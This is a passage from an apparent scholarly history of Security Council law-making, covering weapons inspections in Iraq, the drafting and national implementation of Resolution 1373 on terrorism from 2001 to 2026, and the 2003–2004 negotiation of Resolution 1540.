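Bombing destroyed a third of all the chemical munitions but less than a fifth of the filled ones, the only kind ready for use. Supervised destruction eliminated about three-quarters of the filled munitions and 411 of the 412.5 tonnes of agent in bulk storage. UNSCOM could not verify every figure, and the 550 mustard-gas shells that Iraq reported lost after the war were never found. Similarly, 133 of the banned missiles survived the fighting. The war did more damage to the nuclear programme, where bombing ruined many installations but missed plants that nobody in the coalition knew about. On the physical evidence, the inspections under Resolution 687 therefore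 removed more usable weapons than six weeks of air attack.

The inspections would not have happened without Iraq's defeat, however, and the threat of force often decided whether they continued. In 1991, Iraq released the inspectors it had held in a car park after a threat of enforcement. It allowed UNSCOM's flights in January 1993 after air raids, and in October 1994 it pulled back its troops and resumed cooperation as American forces moved towards Kuwait. When the Council demanded immediate access in Resolution 1060 on 12 June 1996, there was no prospect of military force, and Iraq turned away another team the next day.

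Force alone does not explain Iraq's cooperation. Iraq accepted long-term monitoring in November 1993 after months of talks, while it hoped for relief from sanctions. The Survey Group thought ending sanctions was Saddam's main aim throughout. It attributed the decision not to make new chemical weapons to that aim or to fear of attack if someone found them, but did not claim to know which mattered more.

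Iraq had no inspectors from December 1998 to November 2002, which makes it possible to roughly separate the effect of inspections from that of sanctions and the threat of air strikes. Both the sanctions and the threat continued, though by 2000 oil smuggling and trade deals with neighbouring states had badly weakened the sanctions. The government earned about $11 billion outside UN control between the early 1990s and 2003. As far as the Survey Group could find, Iraq did not restart its nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programmes during the years without inspectors. It did speed up its missile work, fielded the Al Samud II and designed missiles with ranges of 400 to 1,000 kilometres. On this evidence, the embargo and the fear of attack were enough to keep Iraq away from the most dangerous weapons, but only inspectors kept it within the limits on missiles, where it could pass off a breach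 as permitted work.

The Council formally closed the matter only on 15 December 2010, when it ended the weapons provisions of Resolution 687 in Resolution 1957. It had adopted those provisions nineteen years and eight months earlier, with a 120-day timetable.

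## Resolution 1373, adopted 17 days after 11 September 2001

In the decade after the Gulf War, the Security Council set up war crimes tribunals, governed territories and settled a border. As Marschik (2005) points out in *The Security Council as World Legislator*, each of these measures dealt with a conflict in a particular place. On 28 September 2001 the Council broke with this practice by ordering every state to change its criminal law, banking rules and border controls to fight terrorism in general.

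### From the attacks to the vote

Hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people in New York, Washington and Pennsylvania on 11 September 2001. The Council met the next afternoon, and its members broke with tradition by standing to adopt Resolution 1368 unanimously, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Condemns, ‘in Strongest Terms’, Terrorist Attacks on United States* (2001). The Council recognised the right of self-defence and declared that the attacks, "like any act of international terrorism", were a threat to the peace. That finding also covered future acts of international terrorism, and the Council used it again two weeks later. But Resolution 1368 imposed no duties on states and only called on them to help bring those responsible to justice and to redouble their efforts against terrorism.

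It was unclear for some time what the Council would do next. John Negroponte presented his credentials as American ambassador on 19 September. When reporters asked him the next day whether the United States wanted the Council to authorise force, he said that Washington had not ruled out any option, according to VOA, the American government's broadcaster. The United States did not ask for that authority. It relied on self-defence when it began bombing Afghanistan on 7 October, and it used the Council to place duties on other governments.

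The United States took much of the resolution's content from its own new policy. On 24 September President George W. Bush announced an executive order that froze the American assets of 27 people and organisations and barred Americans from dealing with them. Two days later the United States gave a draft resolution to the other four permanent members, and on 27 September it held informal consultations with all fifteen members of the Council. *A Quest for Legitimacy* (Ahrnens, 2007) puts the time from first draft to vote at little more than 48 hours. The sponsors consulted no state outside the Council. According to Roberto Lavalle, a Guatemalan diplomat, they did not change a word of the American text.

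The official record of the vote, the UN Security Council's *4385th meeting* (2001), is two pages long. The French president of the Council, Jean-David Levitte, opened the meeting at 9.55 p.m. and asked whether anyone objected to voting on the draft. All fifteen members raised their hands in favour, nobody gave a speech, and he closed the meeting at 10 p.m. According to the United Nations press release, *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Wide-Ranging Anti-Terrorism Resolution* (2001), the meeting took place an hour later and lasted three minutes.

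The Council's discussions count under the Namibia test, but the public record for Resolution 1373 contains none, because the Council keeps no official record of its informal consultations. A government that wants to know what "safe haven" means, or how soon "without delay" requires it to act, has little to consult besides the text.

### Eleven orders and seven appeals

The Council acted under Chapter VII, opening paragraphs 1 and 2 with "Decides" and paragraph 3 with "Calls upon". Ahrnens counts eighteen directives to states in the three paragraphs, of which eleven are binding.

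The drafters reworked existing texts for most of them. They could draw on the 1999 International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism and two Council resolutions. In Resolution 1269 (1999) the Council had urged all states to cooperate against terrorism. In Resolution 1333 (2000) it had ordered sanctions against the Taliban, who then ruled most of Afghanistan, and against Osama bin Laden's network. The table shows how closely the new text followed the earlier ones.

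| Paragraph | What states must or should do | Force | Nearest earlier text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1(a) | Prevent and suppress the financing of terrorist acts | Binding | Resolution 1269, as an appeal |
| 1(b) | Make it a crime to provide or collect money for terrorist acts | Binding | Financing Convention |
| 1(c), 1(d) | Freeze the assets of terrorists and their helpers, and stop others from funding them | Binding | Resolution 1333, against bin Laden's network |
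| 2(a), 2(b), 2(d) | Give terrorists no support, act to prevent attacks, and stop terrorists using the territory against other states | Binding | General Assembly declaration of 1970, in part |
| 2(c) | Deny safe haven | Binding | Resolution 1269, as an appeal |
| 2(e) | Bring offenders to justice and make terrorist acts serious crimes | Binding | Financing Convention, for financing only |
| 2(f) | Help other states with criminal investigations | Binding | Financing Convention |
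| 2(g) | Control borders and prevent the forging of travel papers | Binding | None of these |
| 3(a)–(c) | Exchange information and cooperate | Urged | Resolution 1269, in part |
| 3(d), 3(e) | Join and carry out the terrorism treaties | Urged | Resolution 1269 |
| 3(f), 3(g) | Check asylum seekers for involvement in terrorism, and do not accept political motives as a reason to refuse extradition | Urged | Resolution 1269 and the Financing Convention |

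Resolution 1373 gave states no schedule, although the Council had given Iraq one in 1991. The only indication of time in its eleven binding directives is the requirement to freeze assets "without delay". The Council also left it to each government to decide whose assets to freeze, whereas a Council committee draws up the list of names under the sanctions on the Taliban and al-Qaeda, as Mirzaei Yengejeh (2016) explains in *Law-Making by the Security Council in Areas of Counter-Terrorism And Non-Proliferation*.

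The Council probably urged states to join treaties, rather than ordering them to, because an order would have made ratification almost meaningless. Its treatment of human rights is harder to defend. Grodin observes in *Making the World Safe for Democracy* that the Council mentioned human rights only in its appeals, where it asked states to respect human rights standards when checking asylum seekers. It attached no such condition to its orders to punish people and freeze their money.

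In paragraph 5 the Council declared terrorism contrary to the purposes of the UN. This had practical effect because refugee law denies protection to people guilty of acts contrary to those purposes. In paragraph 6 the Council created the Counter-Terrorism Committee and called upon states to report to the committee within 90 days, by 27 December 2001. Although "calls upon" is the language of an appeal, the committee's British chairman, Jeremy Greenstock, said in January 2003 that it would hold any state that had not reported to be in breach of the resolution.

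In paragraph 8 the Council said it was determined to take "all necessary steps" to ensure that states implement the resolution. This is close to "all necessary means", the phrase it had used to authorise the war over Kuwait, and lawyers disagreed about whether the paragraph permitted force. Michael Byers, an international lawyer whom Ahrnens quotes, thought it did not, but believed it gave the United States an arguable case for using force if it ever wanted one. President Vladimir Putin cited the resolution when he wrote to the Council that Russia might have to use force in self-defence because Georgia was violating it.

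### What was new about it

On 27 September Negroponte told reporters that the draft relied heavily on precedent. *UN Security Council Enacts New Measures Against Terrorism* (Aita, 2001) reported that he called the adopted text "unprecedented" the next day. Both descriptions were fair, since the resolution combined old elements in a new way.

Earlier sanctions bound every state, but only against a named target. Resolution 661, for example, required Chile to stop trading with Iraq but did not otherwise restrict its economy. Resolution 1373 names no country, organisation or person. It governs how every state polices its own banks, courts and borders, whether or not it has any terrorists. Most of these duties are meant to prevent attacks that nobody has yet planned, whereas the earlier sanctions punished or contained a target for what it had already done.

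The resolution also has no end date, whereas the Council had limited the measures in Resolution 1333 to twelve months, in keeping with its caution after Iraq. Because Resolution 1373 treats any act of international terrorism as a threat, no single event, such as the fall of the Taliban, could make it obsolete. The United States later told the Council that the resolution and its committee had no time limits and would continue until the Council was satisfied. Any permanent member can therefore use the reverse veto to block the resolution's termination, as with the Iraq sanctions.

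None of this was possible under the earlier resolutions alone. Resolution 1269 applied to all states, covered terrorism everywhere and had no expiry, but it only called on states to act. Resolution 1333 was binding, but only for one year and against one enemy. Resolution 1373 became legislative by combining the scope of Resolution 1269 with the binding force of Resolution 1333, a step that Wang and other lawyers think the Charter does not allow.

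### A treaty with four parties

The Financing Convention made the American draft possible at such short notice. The General Assembly commissioned the convention in December 1998, on a French proposal, and adopted it on 9 December 1999. It was to enter into force thirty days after the twenty-second ratification. When the Council voted in September 2001, nearly twenty-two months after the convention's adoption, only Botswana, Sri Lanka, the United Kingdom and Uzbekistan had ratified it.

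Resolution 1373 copied the core of the convention's offence. Under both texts, a person commits a crime by wilfully providing or collecting funds, "by any means, directly or indirectly", intending or knowing that they will be used for certain acts. The resolution goes further than the convention in three ways. The convention refers to nine older treaties on crimes such as hijacking, hostage-taking and bombing, and a state that has not joined one of them may declare that it does not count. The resolution has no such exemption. The convention covers money meant for attacks, while the resolution requires states to freeze everything a terrorist owns. A state can also leave the convention on a year's notice, but it cannot withdraw from the resolution.

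Mirzaei Yengejeh rejects the sympathetic reading of the resolution as a stopgap until the convention took effect, because the resolution is broader than the convention and stayed in force alongside it. He concludes that the Council created confusion by leaving two sets of rules on the same subject. That seems overstated for most governments, since a state that obeys the broader rules will usually satisfy the narrower ones.

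| | Financing Convention | Resolution 1373 |
|---|---|---|
| Work on the text begins | December 1998 | After 11 September 2001 |
| Adoption | 9 December 1999 | 28 September 2001 |
| Legal force | 10 April 2002 | 28 September 2001 |
| States bound on that day | Those that had ratified, at least 22 | All 189 UN members |

The comparison slightly overstates the resolution's advantage in speed. The Council needed only two days for its text partly because the Assembly's lawyers had already spent a year on theirs. The treaty also gained parties faster after the attacks, with four in its first twenty-two months and at least eighteen more in the following five and a half. Negroponte credited Resolution 1373 with this momentum, though the attacks alone would have persuaded some parliaments. The United States, which had got the rules through the Council in two days, took nine months to join the convention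 itself, ratifying it on 26 June 2002.

### The missing definition

Paragraph 2(e) requires every state to treat terrorist acts as serious crimes, but the Council deliberately left "terrorist act" undefined. According to Eric Rosand, an American official whose account Grodin follows, the sponsors wanted to avoid a long and divisive debate.

The drafters of Resolution 1373 had a model for defining terrorism. The Financing Convention follows its list of nine treaties with a general clause on any other act meant to kill or seriously injure civilians in order to intimidate a population or compel a government. This clause effectively defines terrorism, though it is not labeled a definition. The drafters copied the convention's sentence up to the point where this definition begins, and wrote "terrorist acts" in its place.

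The general clause would have caused trouble in the Council because it makes no exception for people fighting a foreign occupation. Egypt, Jordan and Syria each entered a reservation on this point when they joined the convention. States can join a treaty with such a reservation but cannot attach one to a binding Council decision, so a definition in the resolution would have forced such governments, and their allies on the Council, to oppose it before the vote.

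The General Assembly's negotiations that autumn show how long such a fight could last. Its members were working on a comprehensive convention against terrorism, and they disagreed mainly over how to define terrorism and whose armed forces to exclude. The attacks made the talks more urgent, and many governments wanted a treaty partly to balance the Council's new power. The talks still reached a dead end by October 2001, and Ahrnens found no significant movement in the following years.

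Leaving out a definition of terrorism saved time and won support, because each government could apply the duties to the people it already regarded as terrorists. Rosand thought this freedom might help to explain why some governments welcomed the resolution so warmly. It also made the duties less uniform. Syria soon based its report to the committee on an Arab treaty that excludes struggle against foreign occupation from terrorism, and Greenstock's committee declined to settle the question. Greenstock said that if the committee had to decide, it would treat as terrorism whatever all fifteen members agreed was terrorism.

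### Shock, text and sympathy

The attacks plainly made the resolution possible. The convention's wording had been available since 1999, but nobody had persuaded the Council to impose it. An earlier attack on the United States had not had this effect. After al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania on 7 August 1998, killing more than 200 people, the Council condemned terrorism within six days but took fourteen months to order sanctions, and only against the Taliban. The scale and location of the 2001 attacks both mattered. Some UN diplomats, shaken by what they had experienced in New York, reportedly pressed their own governments to accept the strongest possible language.

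Yet the shock cannot explain the speed by itself, since the Assembly's talks failed despite it. Shock was also not enough when the victim was another permanent member. In September 2004 gunmen seized a school at Beslan in southern Russia, and more than 300 civilians died, over half of them children. Russia proposed a resolution that included a paragraph outlining what terrorism is. The Council took five weeks to adopt it, as Resolution 1566, and Brazil insisted that the surviving paragraph was compromise language and not a definition. Although the Council acted under Chapter VII, it imposed no new general duties on UN members.

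Beslan differs from 2001 in other ways, including three years of growing unease about American policy, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the definition. Together with the stalled Assembly talks, however, it suggests that borrowing existing wording and leaving terrorism undefined sped up adoption more than sympathy for the United States did. The United States showed no one a draft until most of the seventeen days had passed, and members or their lawyers had already seen most of the phrases in it.

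Sympathy ensured that no permanent member cast a veto or asked for more time, though each also had its own reasons to vote yes. France had proposed the Financing Convention, and Britain had already ratified it. Russia was fighting separatists in Chechnya, China faced separatists in Xinjiang, and both governments called them terrorists. The resolution also required nothing that the five would have found hard to do.

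The elected members had enough votes to defeat the draft. Sympathy probably explains their support better than it explains the permanent five's, because the elected members had one day to consult their capitals on the rules they were accepting. Outside the Council, UN News' *General Assembly opens weeklong debate on fighting international terrorism* describes broad support for the resolution among more than twenty speakers in the debate, which began on 1 October. Secretary-General Kofi Annan praised the Council there for "acting so swiftly". Twenty-three non-members asked to speak at the Council's first open meeting on the subject, in January 2002, and none expressed regret about the resolution.

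Some diplomats who had worked on the text of Resolution 1373 later admitted to the *Financial Times* that they had not considered all its possible consequences.

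## What states did with Resolution 1373, 2001–2026

States' first task was to report to the Counter-Terrorism Committee by 27 December 2001. The United States filed its report on 19 December (Aita, 2001, *U.S. Submits Counter-terrorism Report to UN*).

### Twenty-one months to collect the first reports

The Southeast Missourian's *Many nations not reporting to counterterrorism board* gives 117 as the number of members that had reported two weeks after the deadline. McMahon (2002) reported that 117 of the 189 members had met the deadline, but the number that reported on time was probably lower. Later counts come from the committee's briefings to the Council.

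| Date | UN members that had reported | Share of members |
|---|---|---|
| Early January 2002 | 117 of 189 | 62% |
| April 2002 | 139 of 189 | 74% |
| June 2002 | 160 of 189 | 85% |
| April 2003 | 188 of 191 | 98% |
| 30 June 2003 | 191 of 191 | 100% |

The April 2002 figure needs a small correction. The United Nations summary of that briefing gives 143 reports and 50 missing states, together four more than the membership, so four of the reports must have come from outside it. The last three states to report were Sao Tome and Principe, Swaziland and Vanuatu (UN News, *Security Council calls on UN Member States to submit counter-terrorism reports*, 2003). All three had small civil services, and none had much of a terrorism problem.

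States therefore took twenty-one months to comply with the 90-day deadline. They were less punctual with the follow-up reports the committee requested. By the end of June 2003 it had received 154 second reports and 35 third ones (United Nations press summary), and three months later 48 states were late. The reporting also strained the UN. Secretary-General Kofi Annan told the Council in January 2002 that national reports were taking up more than a quarter of its documentation resources (United Nations account of the meeting).

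These figures measure only whether a government answered. A state could describe its existing laws, change nothing and still count as having reported. Greenstock, the committee's chairman, expected many states to need help drafting laws, especially on financial controls.

### How the committee reviews a state

In the first years, the committee's experts read each report, and the committee replied by confidential letter, asking for more information, pointing out gaps in the law or suggesting who might help to fill them. Greenstock told the Council that the committee was not a tribunal, that it would not define terrorism in law or publish lists of terrorist organisations, and that it would hand political disputes back to the Council.

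In 2004 the Council gave the committee a permanent staff of experts, the Counter-Terrorism Committee Executive Directorate. The UN Counter-Terrorism Committee's *What We Do* describes the committee's two main tools. One is a detailed written assessment of each state, based on information from the government, international organisations and public sources. The directorate shows it only to the state concerned. The other is a visit, which requires the host government's approval.

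By September 2024 the directorate had made more than 205 visits to some 119 states, so about seventy UN members had never received one. The number of states visited had barely risen from the 117 the committee reported in 2021 (UN Counter-Terrorism Committee's *Counter-Terrorism Committee adopts updated Global Surveys* (2021)). Hungary, a member of the European Union, had its first visit in June 2025, nearly twenty-four years after the resolution. The experts made 72 recommendations, and Hungary published the full report in July 2026 (UN Counter-Terrorism Committee's *Hungary makes the Counter-Terrorism Committee’s assessment visit report public* (2026)).

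The committee cannot punish anyone, and the Council has never imposed sanctions on a government solely for failing to carry out Resolution 1373. Most of the pressure has come from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. In October 2001 it added recommendations on terrorist financing, one of which told governments to implement the resolution. It publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and foreign banks then treat business with those countries as risky. Even this pressure works slowly. In January 2002 an American expert quoted by McMahon singled out the United Arab Emirates as a country with well-established banks and "terrible tracking" of money. The FATF did not put the Emirates on its list for closer monitoring until March 2022, and it removed them in February 2024.

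The directorate's latest worldwide assessment, the United Nations' *Global survey of the implementation of Security Council resolution 1373 (2001)* (2021), found that many states had set up specialised police units and that more had revised their laws on terrorist financing. But many of the new financing laws were not fully or consistently applied. States varied in how far they had written the required offences into their criminal codes. Most of the states the committee had visited still had trouble prosecuting terrorism cases, especially when the evidence came from intelligence services or from abroad.

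Even after twenty years, there is no single date by which states had complied with Resolution 1373. Many passed the required laws within a year or two, but the order to "prevent and suppress" the financing of terrorism has no natural end point, so a government can improve every year without fully complying.

### From a Council decision to national law

The United States could move fastest because its president already had the powers. Section 5 of the UN Participation Act of 1945 lets the president regulate or prohibit economic relations and communications with foreign countries and their nationals once the Council has called for measures under Article 41. President Bush cited this section in his September 2001 order freezing terrorists' assets, along with a 1977 law on economic emergencies that lets a president block foreign property without any Council decision.

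The president could not create the crime of financing terrorism by order. Congress had to add it to the criminal code, and did so in June 2002 using the terms of the 1999 Financing Convention. Congress can also pass laws that conflict with Council resolutions. In 1971 it allowed imports of chrome from Rhodesia despite a Council embargo. The next year, a federal appeals court ruled in *Diggs v. Shultz* that Congress was free to do so, even though the imports broke US obligations under the UN Charter. Congress did not restore the embargo until 1977.

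Britain's United Nations Act 1946 is shorter and in one respect wider. Under section 1, ministers may make an Order in Council, a government decree, with whatever provisions seem "necessary or expedient" to apply Article 41 measures. They must lay the order before Parliament, but Parliament does not vote on it. Britain made its first order under Resolution 1373 on 9 October 2001, eleven days after the Council's vote.

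The European Union adopted its regulation on freezing terrorists' assets on 27 December 2001, the last day of the reporting period, which bound banks in all its member states directly. Elsewhere parliaments usually had to act, even in countries whose constitutions treat Council decisions as part of national law. This is because Resolution 1373 does not name the people whose assets banks should freeze or set prison sentences that judges could impose.

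### The British orders in court

The British shortcut worked for eight years. By then the government relied on a 2006 order that let the Treasury freeze the assets of anyone it had reasonable grounds to suspect "is or may be" involved in terrorism. People on the list could not spend money without a licence, and giving them money or goods without one was a crime. Three brothers and another man challenged their listing under this order. One of these four and a fifth man challenged a second order, which applied the Council's own sanctions list for al-Qaeda and the Taliban.

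In *Ahmed v HM Treasury*, decided on 27 January 2010, all seven judges of the UK Supreme Court held that the Treasury's asset-freezing order was ultra vires, meaning beyond its legal powers. Lord Hope, in the leading judgment, agreed with an earlier description of the men subject to the freezes as "effectively prisoners of the state". Resolution 1373 requires states to freeze the assets of people who commit, attempt, take part in or facilitate terrorist acts, but does not mention people who are only under suspicion. Ministers had therefore gone further than the Council required. The general words of the United Nations Act 1946 did not allow them to restrict basic rights so severely, and Parliament had to say so openly if it wanted that result.

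The other order raised a harder problem because the British government had done exactly what the Council demanded. The order froze the assets of everyone on the Council's list, and listed people had no effective way to contest the grounds for their listing in court. The judges quashed its central provision too, by six votes to one. The European Union's highest court had objected to the same defect in 2008, in the first Kadi case.

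The Treasury asked the Supreme Court to suspend its ruling while the government found a replacement, and the court refused. On 10 February, two weeks after the judgment, Parliament passed an emergency act that retroactively revived the Treasury's orders until the end of the year. A permanent act in December raised the standard for a lasting freeze from reasonable suspicion to reasonable belief and gave listed people a full appeal to a court.

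American judges dealt with the problem case by case. In 2009 a federal court in Ohio held that the Treasury had violated the constitution by freezing the assets of KindHearts, an Islamic charity, without a warrant, but the president's order stayed in force. The outcome differed from Britain's partly because of the statutes. Congress had given the president explicit power over property, while Parliament had given ministers a general power to carry out the Council's decisions, and the UK Supreme Court would not read this as permission to override specific rights.

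### The laws that followed

Human Rights Watch, an advocacy group, reported in *In the Name of Security* (2012) that more than 140 countries, over 70 per cent of the UN's members, had passed or revised counter-terrorism laws since the attacks of 2001. The count does not show that each law was a response to the Council, since some governments would have legislated after the attacks anyway. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *The rise of counter terrorism at the UN* nevertheless treats Resolution 1373 as the start of an effort to extend counter-terrorism powers in every member state.

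Parliaments also responded to non-binding texts such as Resolution 1624 (2005), in which the Council called on states to prohibit incitement to terrorism. The directorate counted at least 76 states with an express offence of this kind in November 2015 and 112 in March 2021, according to the United Nations summary of its survey on that resolution.

Because the Council had left terrorism undefined, each government chose whom its new laws would cover. Ethiopia's 2009 law allowed up to twenty years in prison for publishing something that readers were likely to understand as encouraging terrorism. The journalist Eskinder Nega criticised the authorities' use of the law in a column in September 2011. Police arrested him within days, and a court sentenced him to eighteen years. Saudi Arabia's 2014 law counted harming the state's reputation as terrorism, and regulations issued a few weeks later added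 promoting atheism. In December 2020 a Saudi terrorism court convicted Loujain al-Hathloul, who had campaigned for women's right to drive.

McMahon reported in January 2002 that Greenstock was worried some states would use the campaign to suppress domestic opposition. Greenstock said his committee would not get involved in such cases and that he trusted other international organisations to deal with them. But no other body had the committee's access to governments or its authority to ask all of them about their laws. The Council partly corrected its omission in January 2003, when it declared in an annex to Resolution 1456 that measures against terrorism must comply with human rights law. The committee now recommends that states define terrorism clearly and precisely, and the directorate listed faulty definitions among the shortcomings it often found in national law.

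It is uncertain how much of the abuse to blame on Resolution 1373. Egypt's broad definition of terrorism dates from 1992, and a government that controls its courts can usually find another charge to use against dissidents. But even defenders of the resolution admit a connection. *Where did the post-9/11 war on terror go wrong?* (Margolis, 2026), a lawyer's opinion piece that calls the resolution "well-designed", lists China, Saudi Arabia and Egypt among the states that adopted its reforms in laws extreme enough to repress dissidents. The resolution probably made such laws easier to pass and harder for other governments to criticise, since a minister could truthfully say that the Security Council had ordered his country to legislate.

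### What the resolution achieved

The best evidence in Resolution 1373's favour is the growth in treaty membership. In September 2001 only Botswana and the United Kingdom had joined all twelve of the UN's terrorism conventions. By the end of June 2003 thirty-seven states had, according to a UN Security Council meeting record. A speaker at that meeting also said that membership of the Financing Convention had grown by 94 per cent. He must have meant that 94 per cent of its parties had joined since the resolution, because it had only four before then. About 190 states now belong to it. The resolution only urged states to join, so the growth came from the committee's questions and the political mood as much as from any legal duty.

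The resolution also applied to states that had stayed outside the treaties, and it required every government to answer questions about terrorist financing. Before 2001, most had no specific offence of terrorist financing. Margolis thinks the resolution failed in some countries because their governments rejected it, and he cites Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, which are all on the FATF's blacklist. The list is weaker evidence than he suggests, because it is based on several kinds of financial controls, including those against ordinary money laundering, and a state can fail on these without supporting terrorists.

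### The review of September 2026

All fifteen members of the Security Council still supported the Council's approach at the end of 2025. The Global Observatory's *CTED's Mandate Renewal* (2025) had expected budget cuts and UN reform to raise questions about the value of the Council's counter-terrorism directorate (CTED), but on 29 December the Council unanimously extended the directorate's mandate for three years. Agreement broke down in the General Assembly, which since 2006 had updated its own counter-terrorism strategy by consensus every two or three years. Saul's *A House Divided* (2026) recounts that on 1 July 2026 members forced a vote for the first time and could agree only to carry over the 2023 text.

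The Council marked the twenty-fifth anniversary of the attacks with a meeting on 11 September 2026, under France's presidency. Talks on a planned presidential statement were reportedly tense, with members disagreeing over which groups to name and what to say about new technology (Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026)). The Council adopted the statement on the anniversary. It had also adopted a presidential statement on counter-terrorism in 2025 (United Nations (2025)), so Free Press Journal's *Together, We Hunted Down Bin Laden* (2026) was wrong to call the 2026 statement the first in five years.

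In the statement the Council again condemned the 2001 attacks and acknowledged what states and the UN had done since. It expressed deep concern that terrorist attacks were becoming more intense and complex, that deaths were rising and that the threat was spreading to new regions (Xinhua, *UN Security Council voices concern over evolving nature of terrorist attacks*, 2026). Newsbeast's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek report that gives the fullest account, shows that members settled their dispute over names by naming several groups, including the Afghan branch of Islamic State, the Pakistani Taliban and JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate in West Africa. The Council also mentioned drones, cryptocurrencies and the use of new tools for recruitment, financing and planning.

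On the same day, the directorate gave a blunter warning in a new report on propaganda. It described an "acceleration gap", with terrorist groups changing their methods faster than governments could respond (Global Issues' *Terrorist propaganda is outpacing global efforts to stop it, UN report finds* (2026)). The Council responded with a statement that appealed for cooperation, left the main responsibility with individual states and added nothing to their legal duties. The members also agreed that force, policing and intelligence would not defeat terrorism on their own, and that states must protect human rights and settle long conflicts. They had said almost the same in 2025.

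## Negotiating Resolution 1540, 2003–2004

Resolution 1373 contained little about weapons. In paragraph 2(a) the Council ordered states to eliminate the supply of weapons to terrorists, and in paragraph 4 it noted a close connection between terrorism and the illegal movement of nuclear, chemical and biological materials. In a 2001 warning quoted by Ahrnens, Secretary-General Annan said the worst threat would come from a non-state group, or even one person, acquiring and using a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. The Council turned to this problem in its second legislative resolution, Resolution 1540, which it adopted unanimously on 28 April 2004. Agreement took seven months, compared with seventeen days for Resolution 1373.

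### Bush's proposal and the Khan network

In a speech to the General Assembly on 23 September 2003, President Bush asked the Security Council for a resolution calling on all states to make the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction a crime, adopt strict export controls and secure sensitive materials on their territory. The idea was partly British. According to Datan (2005), in *Security Council Resolution 1540*, Britain had circulated an informal paper in the European Union early in 2003 on a "Counter-Proliferation Committee", modelled on the committee that follows up Resolution 1373. Two days after Bush spoke, the British foreign secretary, Jack Straw, told the Assembly that the Council had not addressed proliferation for ten years.

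The best-known example of the trade that Bush wanted to stop came to light after his speech. A. Q. Khan, a metallurgist who had led Pakistan's uranium enrichment work, had sold centrifuge technology for years through middlemen in several countries. In October 2003 American and British agents had a German-owned ship, the BBC China, diverted to Italy, where searchers found centrifuge parts from a Malaysian factory bound for Libya. Libya renounced its weapons programmes in December. In February 2004 Khan confessed on Pakistani television, and the government pardoned him the next day. McMahon reported that Pakistan admitted the network had sold nuclear parts to North Korea and Libya. On 11 February Bush described the network in another speech and urged the Council to pass his resolution quickly.

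The proposal therefore cannot have been a response to the public scandal, although American intelligence already knew about some of Khan's dealings. The scandal did make the proposal harder to dismiss, because it proved that nuclear technology was for sale. The sponsors could already point to the sarin attack on the Tokyo underground in 1995, the anthrax letters of 2001 and Osama bin Laden's remark that acquiring such weapons was a duty.

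### Five months among the permanent members

Datan dates the first draft among the five permanent members to October 2003, while Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540* puts the American draft in December. Pakistan's ambassador later complained about five months of talks among the permanent members, which fits Datan's date better. The five discussed American, Russian and combined versions, sometimes with a new draft every three or four days.

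Small edits in these months settled much of the final text. On 16 December the draft did not mention Chapter VII. By 19 December the drafters had put "Acting under Chapter VII" before the two paragraphs on national laws and controls. They had also added "enforce" to the paragraph on controls and extended the controls to equipment and technology, much of which has civilian uses. By January the reference to Chapter VII covered every operative paragraph.

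The five disagreed most over interdiction, the stopping and searching of ships and aircraft that might carry weapons or parts. In May 2003 Bush had announced the Proliferation Security Initiative, in which a group of willing states agreed to intercept such cargoes. On the high seas a ship normally answers only to the state whose flag it flies, so a Council text endorsing interception would have given the initiative legal cover. The December drafts called on all states "to prevent, and if necessary interdict" suspect shipments, to the extent that national and international law allowed. The word "interdict" stayed in the drafts through February 2004, but a draft of 24 March replaced it with an appeal for "cooperative action to prevent illicit trafficking". China, the last of the five to agree, did so only after this change. Its ambassador later told the Council that the sponsors had deleted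 the word at China's request. Because the earlier wording was also only an appeal, the United States lost a useful endorsement but no binding power.

The ten elected members formally joined the talks in March. By then early drafts had reached other governments, the press and campaigners. According to Datan, this was deliberate, because the negotiators knew that such a sensitive text needed outside views. Disarmament groups used the drafts to lobby for a public Council meeting, which Canada, Mexico, New Zealand, South Africa, Sweden and Switzerland also requested. On 6 April the sponsors met the Non-Aligned Movement, the largest grouping of developing countries. Two days later Brazil, an elected member, circulated an alternative approach that avoided the word "non-proliferation" and referred instead to denying non-state actors access to the weapons. The sponsors did not adopt it, but they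 revised their own text on 15 April.

### The debate of 22 April 2004

Fifty-one states spoke in the open debate, fifteen of them Council members, with a limit of four minutes each. The first speaker, from the Philippines, said that "those who are bound should be heard". The record of the morning session, the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting* (2004), and that of the afternoon, the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting (Resumption 1)* (2004), show that almost every speaker accepted the aim. Their objections concerned who was making the rules and what the rules meant:

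- Pakistan, then an elected member, asked whether the Council had any right to prescribe legislation. It argued that the danger was real but not imminent, and so not a threat to the peace under Article 39. It feared that the words "combat by all means" could justify force, and it thought the committee unnecessary.
- India accepted that the matter was urgent but objected to the Council's growing habit of legislating for all states. It complained that the reporting required under Resolution 1373 had produced more bureaucracy than results. It also refused in advance any obligation drawn from treaties it had not joined.
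- Iran said that the Charter did not let the Council act as "a global legislature". It called the draft's mention of disarmament cosmetic and noted that the definition of "means of delivery" left out fighter aircraft.
- Egypt argued that the Council's work was by nature immediate and temporary, which made it a poor author of lasting arrangements. It wanted the Council's measures to last only until states had ratified a treaty.
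- Cuba feared that the United States and its partners would use the text to justify boarding foreign ships, even though the word "interdict" had gone.
- Indonesia held that states could take on legal obligations only voluntarily.

Nepal's ambassador warned the Council against becoming "a world legislature, a world administration and a world court rolled into one". Mexico's ambassador worried about the precedent the resolution might set for handling other new issues on the world agenda.

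Several of these speakers had interests at stake. India and Pakistan had nuclear weapons and were outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), so general rules on nuclear exports affected them more than most states. For New Zealand, one advantage of the draft was that it would restrain states that had chosen to stay out of the treaties. These interests do not make the speakers' arguments wrong, and Switzerland and Japan, which supported action, also worried about the Council making law. Algeria said the Charter gave the Council no mandate to legislate, but accepted an exceptional measure because no treaty covered the danger.

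The sponsors' main answer was that the Council could act quickly. Britain's representative said that only the Council had the necessary speed and authority, and Singapore's pointed out that treaty negotiations could take years. Pakistan replied that existing treaties already required most of the laws in question. This was partly true. The treaties on chemical and biological weapons oblige their members to ban private individuals from making them, but the NPT has no such rule, and no treaty of this kind binds a state that has not joined it.

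### What the objectors changed

The sponsors revised the draft before the debate and again in the six days before the vote. The table compares the main disputed points in the early drafts with the text the Council adopted.

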